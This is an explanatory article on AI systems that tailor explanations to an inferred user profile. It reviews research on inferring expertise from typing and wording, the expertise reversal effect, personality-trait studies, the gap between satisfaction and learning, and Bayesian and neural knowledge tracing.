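# Explanations tailored to an inferred user profile, and how users can correct it

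## What is an inferred user profile, and how does it shape an explanation?

An inferred user profile is a set of statements or scores about a person that a computer system has concluded without the person stating them. A tutoring program may estimate that a pupil has not yet mastered fractions, and a chatbot may note that a user probably works in medicine. Either system can then produce a personalised explanation, whose content, depth, wording or timing depends on the reader's profile. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s, first for teaching and later for help desks, websites and general-purpose chatbots.

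### One question, two answers

If a user asks why some vaccines need a booster, a system that infers the user is a beginner could answer along the lines of *Explaining How Vaccines Work*, public guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The system could explain that protection from vaccines containing no living germ fades over time, and that further doses restore it. For example, adults should get a tetanus booster every ten years.

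If the system takes the same asker for an immunologist, it could draw on a review article such as *Low effectiveness of influenza vaccines vis-à-vis mechanism of protection by vaccines* (Gupta, Alugupalli and Cowell, 2026). IgG, the class of antibody that provides most of the protection after vaccination, has a half-life of 21 days, so its level holds up only while plasma cells keep making it. Some of those cells settle in the bone marrow and produce antibody for years. Vaccination also leaves behind memory B cells, which rest until they meet the same antigen again, then multiply and turn into antibody-producing cells within days. For most diseases, that response is quick enough that people need no booster, even when little antibody remains in the blood. Tetanus and diphtheria are exceptions because a toxin does the damage in both, and protection depends on already having enough antibody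 in circulation.

The two answers differ in vocabulary, depth and reasoning. Both mention tetanus, but as a typical case for the beginner and an exception for the immunologist. The beginner's answer attributes the need for a booster to the type of vaccine, while the immunologist's attributes it to the type of disease. Someone who read only the beginner's answer would expect every non-live vaccine to need boosters for life, which is false for many of them.

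Both answers also leave out a live dispute over whether adults need routine boosters. The World Health Organization has not recommended routine adult boosters against tetanus or diphtheria since 2017, according to *Adults largely don't need tetanus, diphtheria vaccine boosters, researchers say*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The United Kingdom has not recommended them for anyone over 14 since the 1950s, apart from pregnant women and people with tetanus-prone wounds. *Incidence of Tetanus and Diphtheria in Relation to Adult Vaccination Schedules* (2021) compared 31 countries and found no significant decline in tetanus where adults get boosters (risk ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.70). That interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, so the comparison does not settle the question. Still, a person deciding whether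 to book an appointment would probably want to know about the dispute, whether or not they can follow a paragraph on plasma cells, and an estimate of their expertise is a poor guide to why they want an answer.

### The loop

Adaptive systems have very different components, but nearly all of them follow the same loop. The system takes a signal from the user, infers something from it, stores the inference as a profile (for years or for a single answer) and chooses an explanation to suit that profile. The user's reaction becomes the next signal. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) built a chatbot that runs the loop anew for every question.

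Park and colleagues use as signals the words of the question and the rhythm of the typing, which includes how long each key stays down, the gaps between keys, and the number of backspaces. Forty participants, mostly university students, typed 1,270 questions on chemistry, computer science and business, and rated their own expertise on each one from novice to expert. The more expert they were, the faster and more evenly they typed technical terms. But Park and colleagues acknowledge that people also type slowly when they are tired, on a strange keyboard, or have a motor impairment. The signals can therefore be misleading before the system infers anything from them. Users can help at this stage by volunteering better information, for instance by adding to the question that they are a nurse and know the basics.

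At the inference stage, the system turns the signal into a claim about the person. One self-rated expert in computer science asked the chatbot to tell them everything it knew about two methods of scheduling tasks on a processor. A language model that saw only the words classed this user as a novice, on the reasoning that people who ask for "everything" want a general overview. With the typing data added, it classed the user as an expert. In another case, the typing data alone led it to class a chemistry beginner who typed fluently as proficient. Using both signals, the system's estimates differed from the participants' own ratings by an average of 0.40 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.16 for the strongest rival method in the study. That comparison makes the new system look somewhat better than it is, because about half the ratings were "novice" and a program that guessed "novice"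 every time would have missed by only about 0.95.

Users can intervene in the inference itself only if the system asks them something. The agent in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) asks the user a question, extracts facts from the reply, and only then estimates a level of expertise and writes the answer. Its developers gave their simulated test users strategies for refusing to reply, which is sensible because many real people will not want to answer questions before they get help.

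ExPerT makes a new estimate of the user for each question. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a company's product assistant and set each participant's expertise level before the session began. A mistake in a stored profile can affect every later answer, but the user can in principle find and change it. Estimates made for a single question do less lasting damage when they are wrong, though they usually leave the user nothing to inspect.

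Even with a correct profile, the system can choose an explanation that doesn't suit the user. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level identified it about half the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The figure was 79% for explanations the researchers had picked from the web by hand, on a much smaller set of 40 questions. Raters judged most of GPT-4's explanations to be at high-school level, whatever the intended level. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

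Designers also disagree about how to explain things to readers at a given level. Li and colleagues instructed their assistant to give novices more detail, step-by-step directions and little jargon, and to be succinct with experts. When asked "What is a schema", it gave the novice a fuller answer with an example and the expert a short, technical one. In the *ELI-Why* experiment, explanations were instead longer for graduates, averaging more than eight sentences, compared with under five for elementary readers. Two systems with the same profile of a person could therefore produce explanations of different lengths.

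Last, the user reacts to the explanation. Asking for a simpler or fuller version corrects the current answer, but whether it also corrects the profile depends on the system. A reaction can also mislead the system. If the user asks a follow-up question in the plain words the system just used, it looks like a beginner's question and may reinforce a wrong estimate of the user's expertise.

### What the system holds, and where it came from

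A system's user model is everything it holds about a person, and the inferred profile is one part of it. The user model also includes information the user stated, such as a job title or a self-rating, and behaviour the system observed, such as keystroke timings. In ExPerT, for example, the participant states a rating, the software records the typing, and the language model infers a level.

In practice, systems mix stated facts with inferences. Li and colleagues asked participants for their role and their experience with the product, then used a table, drawn up with experts, of what an average person in each role knows about each part of the product. The role is a stated fact, but the level of knowledge in a particular area is inferred from what is typical of that role. A participant could confirm everything they had entered and still object to the result. ExPerT's best figures also depend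 on such a mixture, because the language model is given ten earlier questions from the same person, each with that person's own rating. Even the agent that asks users about themselves infers a level from their replies.

How long a claim about a user stays true also matters. Traits are fairly stable, such as education or a liking for mental effort, while states are temporary, such as confusion, boredom or the strain of following a difficult argument. Expertise often does not behave like a trait. Participants in Park and colleagues' study revised their self-ratings within a single session, raising them as a topic became familiar and lowering them when they ran into something unexpected. Li and colleagues point out that one user can easily be an expert in one area of a product and a novice in another. A system that mistakes a state for a trait could give someone elementary explanations for months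 because they were lost one evening.

Profiles also differ in whether people can read them directly. Some consist of words or scores, such as an entry in a chatbot's memory (the user information it stores from past conversations), which a person can read and dispute. Others exist only in a language model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. These profiles contain no text for a user to correct, although researchers can sometimes recover an attribute with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activations.

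### From student models to language models

Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, trace the idea of inferring a user profile to SCHOLAR, a 1970 program that taught through dialogue with the learner. GUIDON, a later medical tutor, used the rules of MYCIN, an existing program for medical diagnosis. It worked backwards through those rules from the data a student requested and the hypotheses the student proposed, to find which rules the student was not considering. Other tutors did not model reasoning and instead tracked which kinds of question a student got right. Knowledge tracing, which uses successive answers to estimate the probability that a student has mastered each skill, belongs to this group.

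In the 1980s, researchers applied this idea to programs that explained their own advice. Wallis and Shortliffe fitted explanations to the user's self-rated expertise and preferred amount of detail, so the profile contained only stated information. Kass and Finin set out principles for tailoring, including familiarity and economy. According to Mueller and colleagues, these were exceptions, and explanation systems have generally ignored their users' goals, knowledge and skills.

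Adaptive hypertext followed in the 1990s and spread with the web. An author split a page into chunks and attached a condition to each, so that a paragraph of background appeared only for readers whose recorded knowledge fell below some level. Other systems kept several versions of a page, or hid links that a reader was not ready for. Somebody had to write every variant and rule, which was laborious but meant that a designer could always find the rule that had hidden a paragraph.

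A language model can tailor an explanation without the variants or the rules. It generates the next words from the conversation so far, so a question's phrasing can shift the level of the reply even if no programmer has defined a field for expertise. Developers can still add an explicit profile by writing a level into the model's instructions, as both Park and Li did. Without one, the model may still tailor its replies, leaving no record of what it inferred about the user.

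### Why explanations are a special case

To judge whether a personalised explanation left out something important, readers would already need the knowledge they were looking for. Many other personalised products are easier for people to judge themselves. For example, someone who gets a poor film recommendation finds out by watching the film.

Every good explanation leaves something out. Mueller and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to argue that choosing what not to explain is critical, because spelling out what listeners already understand may suggest to them that they have not understood it. But readers are bad at noticing what an explanation omits.

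Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people an article about a school whose water supply was running out and asked whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's arguments. They rated their information just as adequate as the control group did, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Roughly 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 23% of those who read only the case for staying separate and 55% of the control group. The scenario was hypothetical, and the researchers removed one side of an argument, whereas a simplifying system would remove detail. Readers of the booster answers above, though, are in much the same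 position on the dispute over adult boosters as the participants who read only one side.

Plain wording seems to make this worse. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an early experiment in which people read the same medical arguments either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. Readers of the plain version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgement more and felt less need to consult an expert. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) found that 179 participants judged animated summaries of studies more credible in plain language than in scientific language. Showing people a video about the bias beforehand made no difference. However, in one experiment the effect appeared only for claims that fitted what readers already believed, and in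 some studies scientific features such as references raised credibility instead. Extra trust in a simplified account may also do good if the account is accurate.

This finding is a problem for a system that relies on readers' reactions. A reader who gets too simple an answer will often come away satisfied and confident, and so has no reason to react in a way that would correct the profile.

In the second stage of Gehlbach and colleagues' experiment, some of the people who had read one side's arguments received the missing ones. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and their recommendations became similar to those of the control group.

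## Do explanations fitted to the reader work better?

Readers are often satisfied with explanations that are too simple for them, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that tailoring works. Experiments that test what people learned are better evidence, but to support tailoring they must show that different groups learn best from different explanations, a pattern called a crossover interaction. Suppose a worked example raises beginners' test scores by ten points and advanced students' scores by two. Beginners gain more, but the teacher should still give the example to everyone and doesn't need to know which students are beginners. Tailoring would help only if the example lowered advanced students' scores or if they learned more from a different explanation.

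### Prior knowledge

Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003), in *The expertise reversal effect*, reviewed teaching techniques that work very well for inexperienced learners but lose their value, and sometimes do harm, as learners gain experience. They explain this by the limits of working memory, which can handle only a few new items at a time. People get round this limit by learning schemas, stored patterns that let them treat many items as one. Someone who knows geometry sees a square where a beginner sees four lines and four angles. A detailed explanation gives beginners the organisation that a schema would provide. Experts already have a schema, so the same explanation makes them spend effort checking it against what they know.

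In early experiments, beginners learned best from diagrams with explanatory text built in, while more expert learners did best without the text. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a similar result from mathematics. Long written explanations added to an equation did not help advanced students, who could follow the equation by itself.

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 93 students to become "experts" or novices. Both groups read an introduction to statistics, but the experts' version had extra examples and illustrations that made it easier to follow. Some students then learned with instructional explanations and some without. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. Because the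 students were assigned at random, the result can't be explained by more able students needing less help.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that expertise in this field means narrow knowledge of a specific task. Even a student who has read one good introduction can count as an expert in this sense. A note in a chatbot's memory that someone works in medicine is therefore a poor substitute for knowing whether they understand the point being explained.

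The newest meta-analysis of the effect, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), pooled 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, people with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = -0.428). Here d is the gap between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support outscores about 69% of novices with low support, and the average knowledgeable learner with low support outscores about 67% of those with high support. Most researchers would call these effects medium-sized. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were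 few studies from primary schools.

These figures cover many kinds of support, not only explanations, and there is less evidence that superfluous explanations harm experts than the figures suggest. *Rethinking pre-training* names highly detailed explanations and explicit guidance as examples of help that can become counterproductive. The review *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* found only four studies on whether repeating the same content in another form hinders people who already know it, though those studies did suggest that it does. Results on reading are less consistent. Some experiments found that knowledgeable readers understood a text better when it left gaps for them to fill, and others found that the gaps made no difference.

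The effect also leaves open whether experts should get shorter answers, and designers disagree about this. A long, technical answer can still give little support if it skips the basics and leaves the reader to connect the steps. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026) suggests another option. Worked examples seem to help most when they give the reason for each step, but as learners improve, asking them to explain the steps themselves helps them move on to solving problems alone, so a question might serve an advanced reader best.

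The cause of the reversal is also somewhat uncertain. Besides working memory, Tetzlaff and colleagues suggest motivation as a cause, because help makes beginners feel more competent but may make knowledgeable learners feel that someone else is in charge. Both accounts imply that explanations should do less harm to experts who can skip them, though some people who would benefit from an explanation will skip it too.

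### Learning styles

The best-known attempt to match teaching to a trait is the theory of learning styles, which sorts people into visual, auditory and kinaesthetic learners (who learn by moving and doing) and recommends teaching each group in its own style. Learning & the Brain calls the theory thoroughly debunked and cites a 2008 review by Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and Bjork. They argued that evidence for the theory must show a crossover, with visual learners doing best with pictures and auditory learners with speech. Few studies had tested for this, and several of those had results that contradicted the theory.

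The best medium for an explanation depends mostly on the content. Anyone learning the shape of a coastline needs a map, and anyone learning to pronounce a French vowel needs to hear it, whatever they prefer. So a system could correctly infer that a user likes diagrams, yet not help them learn by supplying more.

### Need for cognition and conscientiousness

Researchers at the University of British Columbia have tested two traits that looked more promising. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire. Conscientiousness is how organised, diligent and goal-directed a person is.

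The ACSP applet is a tutoring system that teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, such as timetabling, in which several unknowns must each take a value without breaking any rule. After each action a student takes, the software predicts whether they will learn a lot or a little. To build this predictor, the researchers used records of 110 earlier students, whom a clustering program had sorted into higher and lower learners, and extracted rules for how each group behaved. For example, lower learners often reset the problem, while higher learners paused to think after certain steps. In one evaluation, the software put 84% of students in the right group. When it predicts low learning, it shows a hint, such as advice to use the reset button less.

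The tutor already acted on an inferred profile, but students could not see why they were getting hints. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) added a button to each hint that led to as many as six pages of explanation. One page had the heading "Why am I predicted to be lower learning?" Another showed how the scores were calculated. In the paper's example, a student's actions matched rules worth 432 of the 1,383 points for the lower-learning group, a score of 0.31, and none of the 376 points for the higher-learning group.

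Conati and colleagues recruited 72 people on campus. Participants took tests of 11 characteristics, studied a textbook chapter, sat a pre-test, solved three problems with the tutor and sat a post-test. The tutor gave 25 of them no hints because it rated them as needing none. Of the other 47, 30 could open explanations and 17 could not. Six of the 30 never opened one, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

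The explanations made no detectable difference to learning overall. From pre-test to post-test, students achieved on average 0.49 of the largest possible improvement with explanations and 0.45 without (p = 0.7). Students who read explanations did rate the hints as more helpful, trust them more and want them again. Those ratings are harder to interpret because they exclude the six people who never opened an explanation, and people who chose to open one may have viewed the hints more favorably from the start.

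The traits mattered in different ways:

- Need for cognition affected attention. Students who scored higher on it spent longer looking at the explanations per hint (p = 0.008).
- Conscientiousness affected learning. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, and more conscientious students tended to learn more without them (p = 0.035).
- Reading proficiency affected confusion. Strong readers found the hints less confusing when they had explanations, and weak readers found them more confusing (p = 0.0016).

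The result for conscientiousness is a crossover on learning, the kind of evidence needed to justify tailoring, but it is fragile. Conati and colleagues tested 11 characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number tested. Even if none of them made any difference, 11 independent tests would have about a 43% chance of producing at least one result below p = 0.05. The analysis also included only 41 students. The finding for need for cognition is better supported, because an earlier experiment on music recommendations also found that the trait mattered.

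Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, then redesigned the explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. They reasoned that low need for cognition makes these students ignore explanations, while low conscientiousness means they would benefit from reading them. The new version kept the same wording but automatically opened the first page of the explanation next to the hint. If students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a box asked whether they were sure. That threshold was the median time that students high in need for cognition had spent on explanations in the earlier study.

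All 39 participants had scored below the earlier study's median on both traits. Twenty-three used the new version and 16 the old one, but the researchers dropped three people from the new-version group who had received no hints. Seven of the 16 students using the old version opened an explanation, and three went past its first page. Of the 20 using the new version, 14 went past the first page. Attention per hint averaged 34.1 seconds with the new version and 6.6 with the old (p = 0.001). The learning gain was 0.7 with the new version and 0.2 with the old (p < 0.001, d = 2.88).

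An effect of 2.88 standard deviations is more than five times as large as either effect in the meta-analysis of prior knowledge. An effect that large would mean that how an explanation reaches the reader matters far more than most of what teachers do. It seems more likely that a repeat with more students would find a much smaller one. Bahel and colleagues also report a moderate correlation between attention and learning (0.5), which fits their account. However, two students with the old version read the later pages for far longer than anyone else and learned very little.

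The confirmation box can explain little of the effect. Ten students saw it, seven of them dismissed it, and four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation. Most of the effect probably came from opening the explanations automatically. Of the nine students with the old version who never opened an explanation, three had not noticed the button and four saw no need for an explanation. When the page opens by itself, students don't have to notice the button.

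The bigger problem is that every participant was low in both traits. Without highly conscientious students for comparison, the experiment cannot show whether the new version helps only low scorers or everybody. If it helps everybody, a tutor could open the first page for all its students without inferring anything about them. The music research points the same way. In a first study by Millecamp and colleagues, people had to open the explanations themselves, and need for cognition made a difference. In a follow-up, the explanations were always visible and the difference disappeared, so the trait may mostly affect whether people open them.

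Both British Columbia studies measured the traits with questionnaires instead of having the AI infer them, and in the 2024 experiment the researchers used the scores to decide whom to recruit. Bahel and colleagues say they want to build classifiers that detect such traits during use, from actions on screen or eye movements. Errors by those classifiers would make any benefit smaller than it was with questionnaires.

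### Studies that found little or nothing

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people recruited online to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some decided alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and 192 saw the prediction with an explanation in one of four styles, such as similar past cases or the changes that would have reversed the outcome. Cau and Spano expected people high in need for cognition to make better use of the explanations. But the high group's decisions were no more accurate than the low group's (p = 0.78), and the high group found the task no easier (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the explanation as the second most useful thing on the screen, after the applicant's details, although the researchers had predicted that the low group would rank it last.

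In Cau and Spano's study, the margin of error on accuracy implies that the odds of a correct decision were between about 15% lower and 25% higher for people high in the trait. A large difference is therefore unlikely, though a modest one remains possible. This null result is evidence against the trait mattering much on average. But Cau and Spano did not choose anyone's explanation to suit their score, so it is weaker evidence on whether each group would do best with a different style.

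They also list earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one on nutrition, people high in need for cognition learned more than others from explanations that came without a recommendation. In another, on solving mazes, need for cognition did not affect how much people over-relied on the AI. Cau and Spano suggest that such differences may shrink as tasks get more complex, but this is hard to reconcile with the British Columbia results, which come from a hard task.

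In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) gave 149 people 20 minutes to check comments that a classifier had marked as toxic or non-toxic, with the ten most influential words highlighted in each. They tested whether age, gender, self-rated experience with AI or the "Big Five" personality traits predicted engagement, trust, how well people thought they understood the system, and how well they answered questions about it.

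Only age and openness to new ideas reliably predicted actual understanding. On a test marked out of 15, a person 20 years older scored about one point lower, and a person one point higher on the seven-point openness scale scored about half a point lower. Age and all five personality traits together explained roughly 11% of the variation in scores. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be much more alike than different, and they question the pursuit of explanations personalised to fine-grained characteristics.

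That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the study's data. All participants saw the same kind of explanation, so the study could not test whether older people, for example, would have understood another kind better. Self-rated AI experience predicted nothing, but it is a weak measure of prior knowledge. Nearly all participants rated themselves between 1 and 4 on a scale that ran to 10, and general experience with AI is very different from the task-specific knowledge that matters in the expertise reversal effect.

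### Learning, satisfaction and time

Whether a personalised explanation works better depends on the outcome measured. In the 2021 British Columbia study, explanations raised trust and perceived helpfulness but did not change learning. In the 2024 study, students who used the redesigned version learned more than those who used the old one, but rated its explanations as somewhat more confusing and distracting. These differences in ratings were not statistically significant, though they were large enough that a bigger study might well confirm them. A company that chose between the two versions based on users' ratings of the explanations could have picked the one that taught them less.

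Nimmo and colleagues found the same split within individuals. How well people actually understood the system was almost uncorrelated with how well they thought they understood it (0.014) and with how much they trusted it (0.029). People who felt they understood the system did tend to trust it more (0.204).

Other research has found similar gaps. Conati and colleagues describe a study by Tintarev and Masthoff in which explanations of recommendations mentioned only the features each user cared about. People were more satisfied with these explanations but no more satisfied with the items recommended. Tsai and Brusilovsky studied a system that recommended people to meet at a conference. Users preferred visual explanations to written ones, but the type they preferred was not always the most effective. Ratings of chatbot answers matched to a user's expertise, or of personalised against generic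 answers, also measure satisfaction, so they don't show what people learned.

Time spent is harder to interpret, because more of it can be good or bad. If students spend five times as long looking at an explanation, they may have started to engage with it, or a window may be covering the problem they are trying to solve. An expert who reads three paragraphs of basics and learns nothing loses time, even if their test score is no lower. Software can also record time more easily than any other outcome, so a system that learns from its users' behaviour may end up optimising for it by default.

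### Which characteristics are worth inferring?

The evidence is by far the strongest for tailoring explanations to prior knowledge. The pooled results show a crossover on learning, and at least one experiment produced it by teaching some students background knowledge and not others. Research on explanations of AI advice offers some support too. Bahel and colleagues cite a decision-game experiment by Schaffer and others in which explanations of an AI assistant's suggestions helped only the players who were bad at the game. The better players gained nothing but apparently lost nothing either, so the only reason that study gives for withholding explanations from them is to save their time.

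The claim has limits, though. Prior knowledge is useful for choosing a method and predicts final scores fairly well, but it is almost unrelated to how much people gain. The experiments mostly concern students learning material for a test, whereas many people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer they can use right away. The results also describe groups at the two ends of a scale. Learning & the Brain points out that both knowledge and support are continuous, so the research doesn't identify the point at which a reader stops needing the basics.

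Reading proficiency probably deserves more study than it has had, since the length of the explanations is an obvious mechanism for the British Columbia result. Need for cognition seems to affect whether people look at explanations, which designers can largely deal with by making explanations easier to see. The evidence on conscientiousness is one shaky crossover and one experiment that included no highly conscientious students. The evidence on age is a single correlational study. That study also covers openness, as does Millecamp and colleagues' research on music recommendations, where openness affected which explanations people preferred and how they rated the system. There is no evidence for tailoring explanations to learning styles.

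Tailoring to even a well-supported characteristic helps only if the system infers it correctly often enough. Tetzlaff and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the accuracy needed. Suppose half the readers are novices and the alternative is to give everyone plenty of support. Each knowledgeable reader the system identifies correctly gains 0.428 standard deviations from getting less support, and each novice it mistakes for an expert loses 0.505. Tailoring then beats the uniform approach if the system classifies more than about 54% of readers correctly, which is slightly better than chance. If 80% of readers are novices, the system has to be right about 83% of the time, because there are fewer experts to help and more novices to harm.

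The calculation treats everyone as either a novice or an expert and assumes that the system is equally accurate with both. It also assumes that readers can't get a different explanation, which is less true of a chatbot than of a textbook. A novice who gets an expert's answer will usually notice and can ask for a simpler one, so the more serious of the two mistakes may also be the easier one to correct.

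## How can a system infer what a person knows?

Prior knowledge is the characteristic most worth inferring, but a system cannot observe it directly. It has to infer what people probably know from what they do, such as how they answer an exercise, how they phrase a question or how fast they type. The best evidence is a series of marked answers, which tutoring programs have used for decades. Chatbots rarely get marked answers, so they have to rely on weaker signals.

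### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The standard method for marked answers comes from Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It divides a subject into small skills, such as dividing both sides of an equation by the same number, and assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. The tutor can't see which, so it keeps a probability of mastery for each skill and updates it after every answer. The calculation needs four numbers:

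- L, the prior mastery: the probability that the student already has the skill.
- S, the slip rate: the chance that a student who has the skill gets a question wrong anyway.
- G, the guess rate: the chance that a student who lacks the skill gets a question right.
- T, the learning rate: the chance that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at each practice question.

The update has two steps. First, Bayes' rule revises the probability in the light of the answer:

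After a correct answer: P = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

After a wrong answer: P = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The top of each fraction is the probability that the student has the skill and gives that answer. The bottom is the total probability of that answer, with the skill or without it. The second step allows for the chance that the student has just learned something:

New L = P + (1 − P)T

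Suppose L is 0.3, S is 0.1, G is 0.2 and T is 0.1. If the student answers correctly, the first formula gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66, and the learning step raises that to 0.69. If the student answers wrongly, the second formula gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.56), or 0.05, and the learning step raises that to 0.15.

If the exercise is a true-or-false question instead, G is 0.5. The same correct answer then gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or 0.44, and 0.49 after the learning step. It is weaker evidence because half the people without the skill would also have answered correctly. Any signal is informative only to the extent that people who know the subject and people who don't would behave differently.

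*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes tutors that give a student more practice until the probability for every skill reaches 0.95. With the numbers above, that takes three correct answers in a row, or six if the questions are true-or-false. *BEAGLE* (2026), a program that imitates students, counts a skill as mastered at a lower threshold, 0.7. It uses 0.10 for prior mastery, 0.25 for learning, 0.05 for slips and 0.20 for guesses, so two correct answers bring the probability to 0.87. If two systems reached that estimate for a reader from the same evidence, the one with the 0.95 threshold would explain the basics and the one with the 0.7 threshold would not.

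The method also uses a simplified model of learning. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) points out that in the standard form, a student never forgets a skill, and mastering one skill has no effect on the estimate for any other. A forgetting rate is fairly easy to add, and *StanBKT* (2026) includes one as a fifth number. Links between skills are harder to add, which is one reason researchers turned to neural networks.

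### Checking the estimates against tests

A big advantage of knowledge tracing is that anyone can test its estimates by using them to predict students' answers. The predicted chance that the student gets the next question right is L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G, which is 0.41 at the start of the example and 0.68 after one correct answer.

Corbett and colleagues did this with 25 university students who were learning the programming language Lisp from a tutor. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on three tests, and the students actually scored 88%, 81% and 81%. It was worse at distinguishing between individual students. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test, which was easy and on which scores varied little, and 0.66 on the last.

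The model consistently overestimated students' test scores. After follow-up studies, Corbett and colleagues concluded that some students were learning rules that worked only inside the tutor. The tutor displayed its estimates in a "skill meter", so a student could pass an exercise by choosing whichever operation the meter had not yet ticked off. The less a student knew of the underlying facts, the more the model overestimated their score (a correlation of −0.63). Forgetting did not explain the overestimates, and neither did low motivation, since the students who scored below their predictions had worked longer on the test. These were small studies, but the pattern matters for tailoring because the students whose scores were most overestimated were the ones who most needed a fuller explanation.

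The tutor still seems to have helped. Of the students who practised until the model's estimates of their knowledge were high enough, 56% scored at least 90%, compared with 24% of a group who did only the required problems. But the first group did an average of 29 extra problems, so some or all of the gain may have come from the extra practice, whether or not the estimates that triggered it were accurate.

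### Neural networks and general language models

Deep knowledge tracing replaced the Bayesian model's four numbers with a neural network that reads a student's whole sequence of answers. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) notes that such networks discover links between skills automatically, whereas the Bayesian model treats each skill separately. Later versions use attention, which lets the network weigh any earlier answer when it predicts the next one, and some also use the text of the questions. The drawback is that students can't read and dispute a neural network's internal estimate as they can a score like "fractions: 0.69".

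General-purpose language models can attempt the same task without special training by reading a list of a student's past results. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the education company Eedi, compared them with specialised models in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, using 64,000 answers from 1,600 students. The three specialised models were 71.8% to 72.8% accurate at predicting whether a student's next answer would be right. A baseline that ignored the student got 66.5%. Among the language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also got 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B got 64.6% and GPT-4o-mini got 58.6%. Making 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students would cost under $2 a year with the specialised models and between about $1,200 and $25,000 with the language models.

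Accuracy is a little unfair to the language models here. Two thirds of the answers were correct, so a program can score well by never predicting a mistake, which is useless to a tutor. On the F1 score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, GPT-4o-mini got 0.58, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for the specialised models and about 0.40 for always predicting success. Together, accuracy and F1 imply that GPT-4o-mini caught about two thirds of the mistakes, while the best specialised model caught about half. But GPT-4o-mini also predicted a mistake for about 46% of the correct answers, compared with about 15% for the specialised model.

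Larger language models did no better in *FoundationalASSIST* (2026). Four of them, with up to 120 billion parameters, predicted about 27,700 answers with 52.3% to 56.2% accuracy, while always predicting a correct answer would have scored 51.3%. The language models in both comparisons are much weaker than the best now available, which may do better. Still, training on student records seems to matter more than general ability. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model on such records, and it reached 71.0%, beating every general model in their study.

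Even the best of these systems gained only about six percentage points from knowing the student's history, which suggests that inferring what people know from less information will be difficult.

### Why a conversation is weaker evidence

Knowledge tracing assumes a series of separate questions, each with a known skill and a mark. Conversations don't come with these, so someone has to add them. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used GPT-4o to mark each student reply in tutoring dialogues as right or wrong and label it with the school mathematics standards it involved. They then trained a version of Llama 3.1 to predict from the dialogue so far whether the student's next reply would be right.

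The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct reply above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is chance. On 153 real conversations between students and Khan Academy's chatbot tutor, the older tracing methods scored between 47% and 53%, and the language model scored 66%. The language model predicted 58% of replies correctly, no better than always predicting the more common outcome. Its AUC was 77% on a set of 2,823 dialogues, but GPT-3.5 played the students in those. Tracing knowledge from ordinary exercises can reach an AUC above 80%.

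Several things make it harder to infer what a student knows from tutoring conversations. Students often ask for clarification, skip to the end or request a different problem instead of answering the tutor's question. The conversations average only four or five marked replies. Nearly 60% of those replies involved more than one skill, so a wrong answer doesn't show which skill the student lacks. GPT-4o's marks can also be wrong. On a subset of final replies that people also marked, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time and the human markers 86%.

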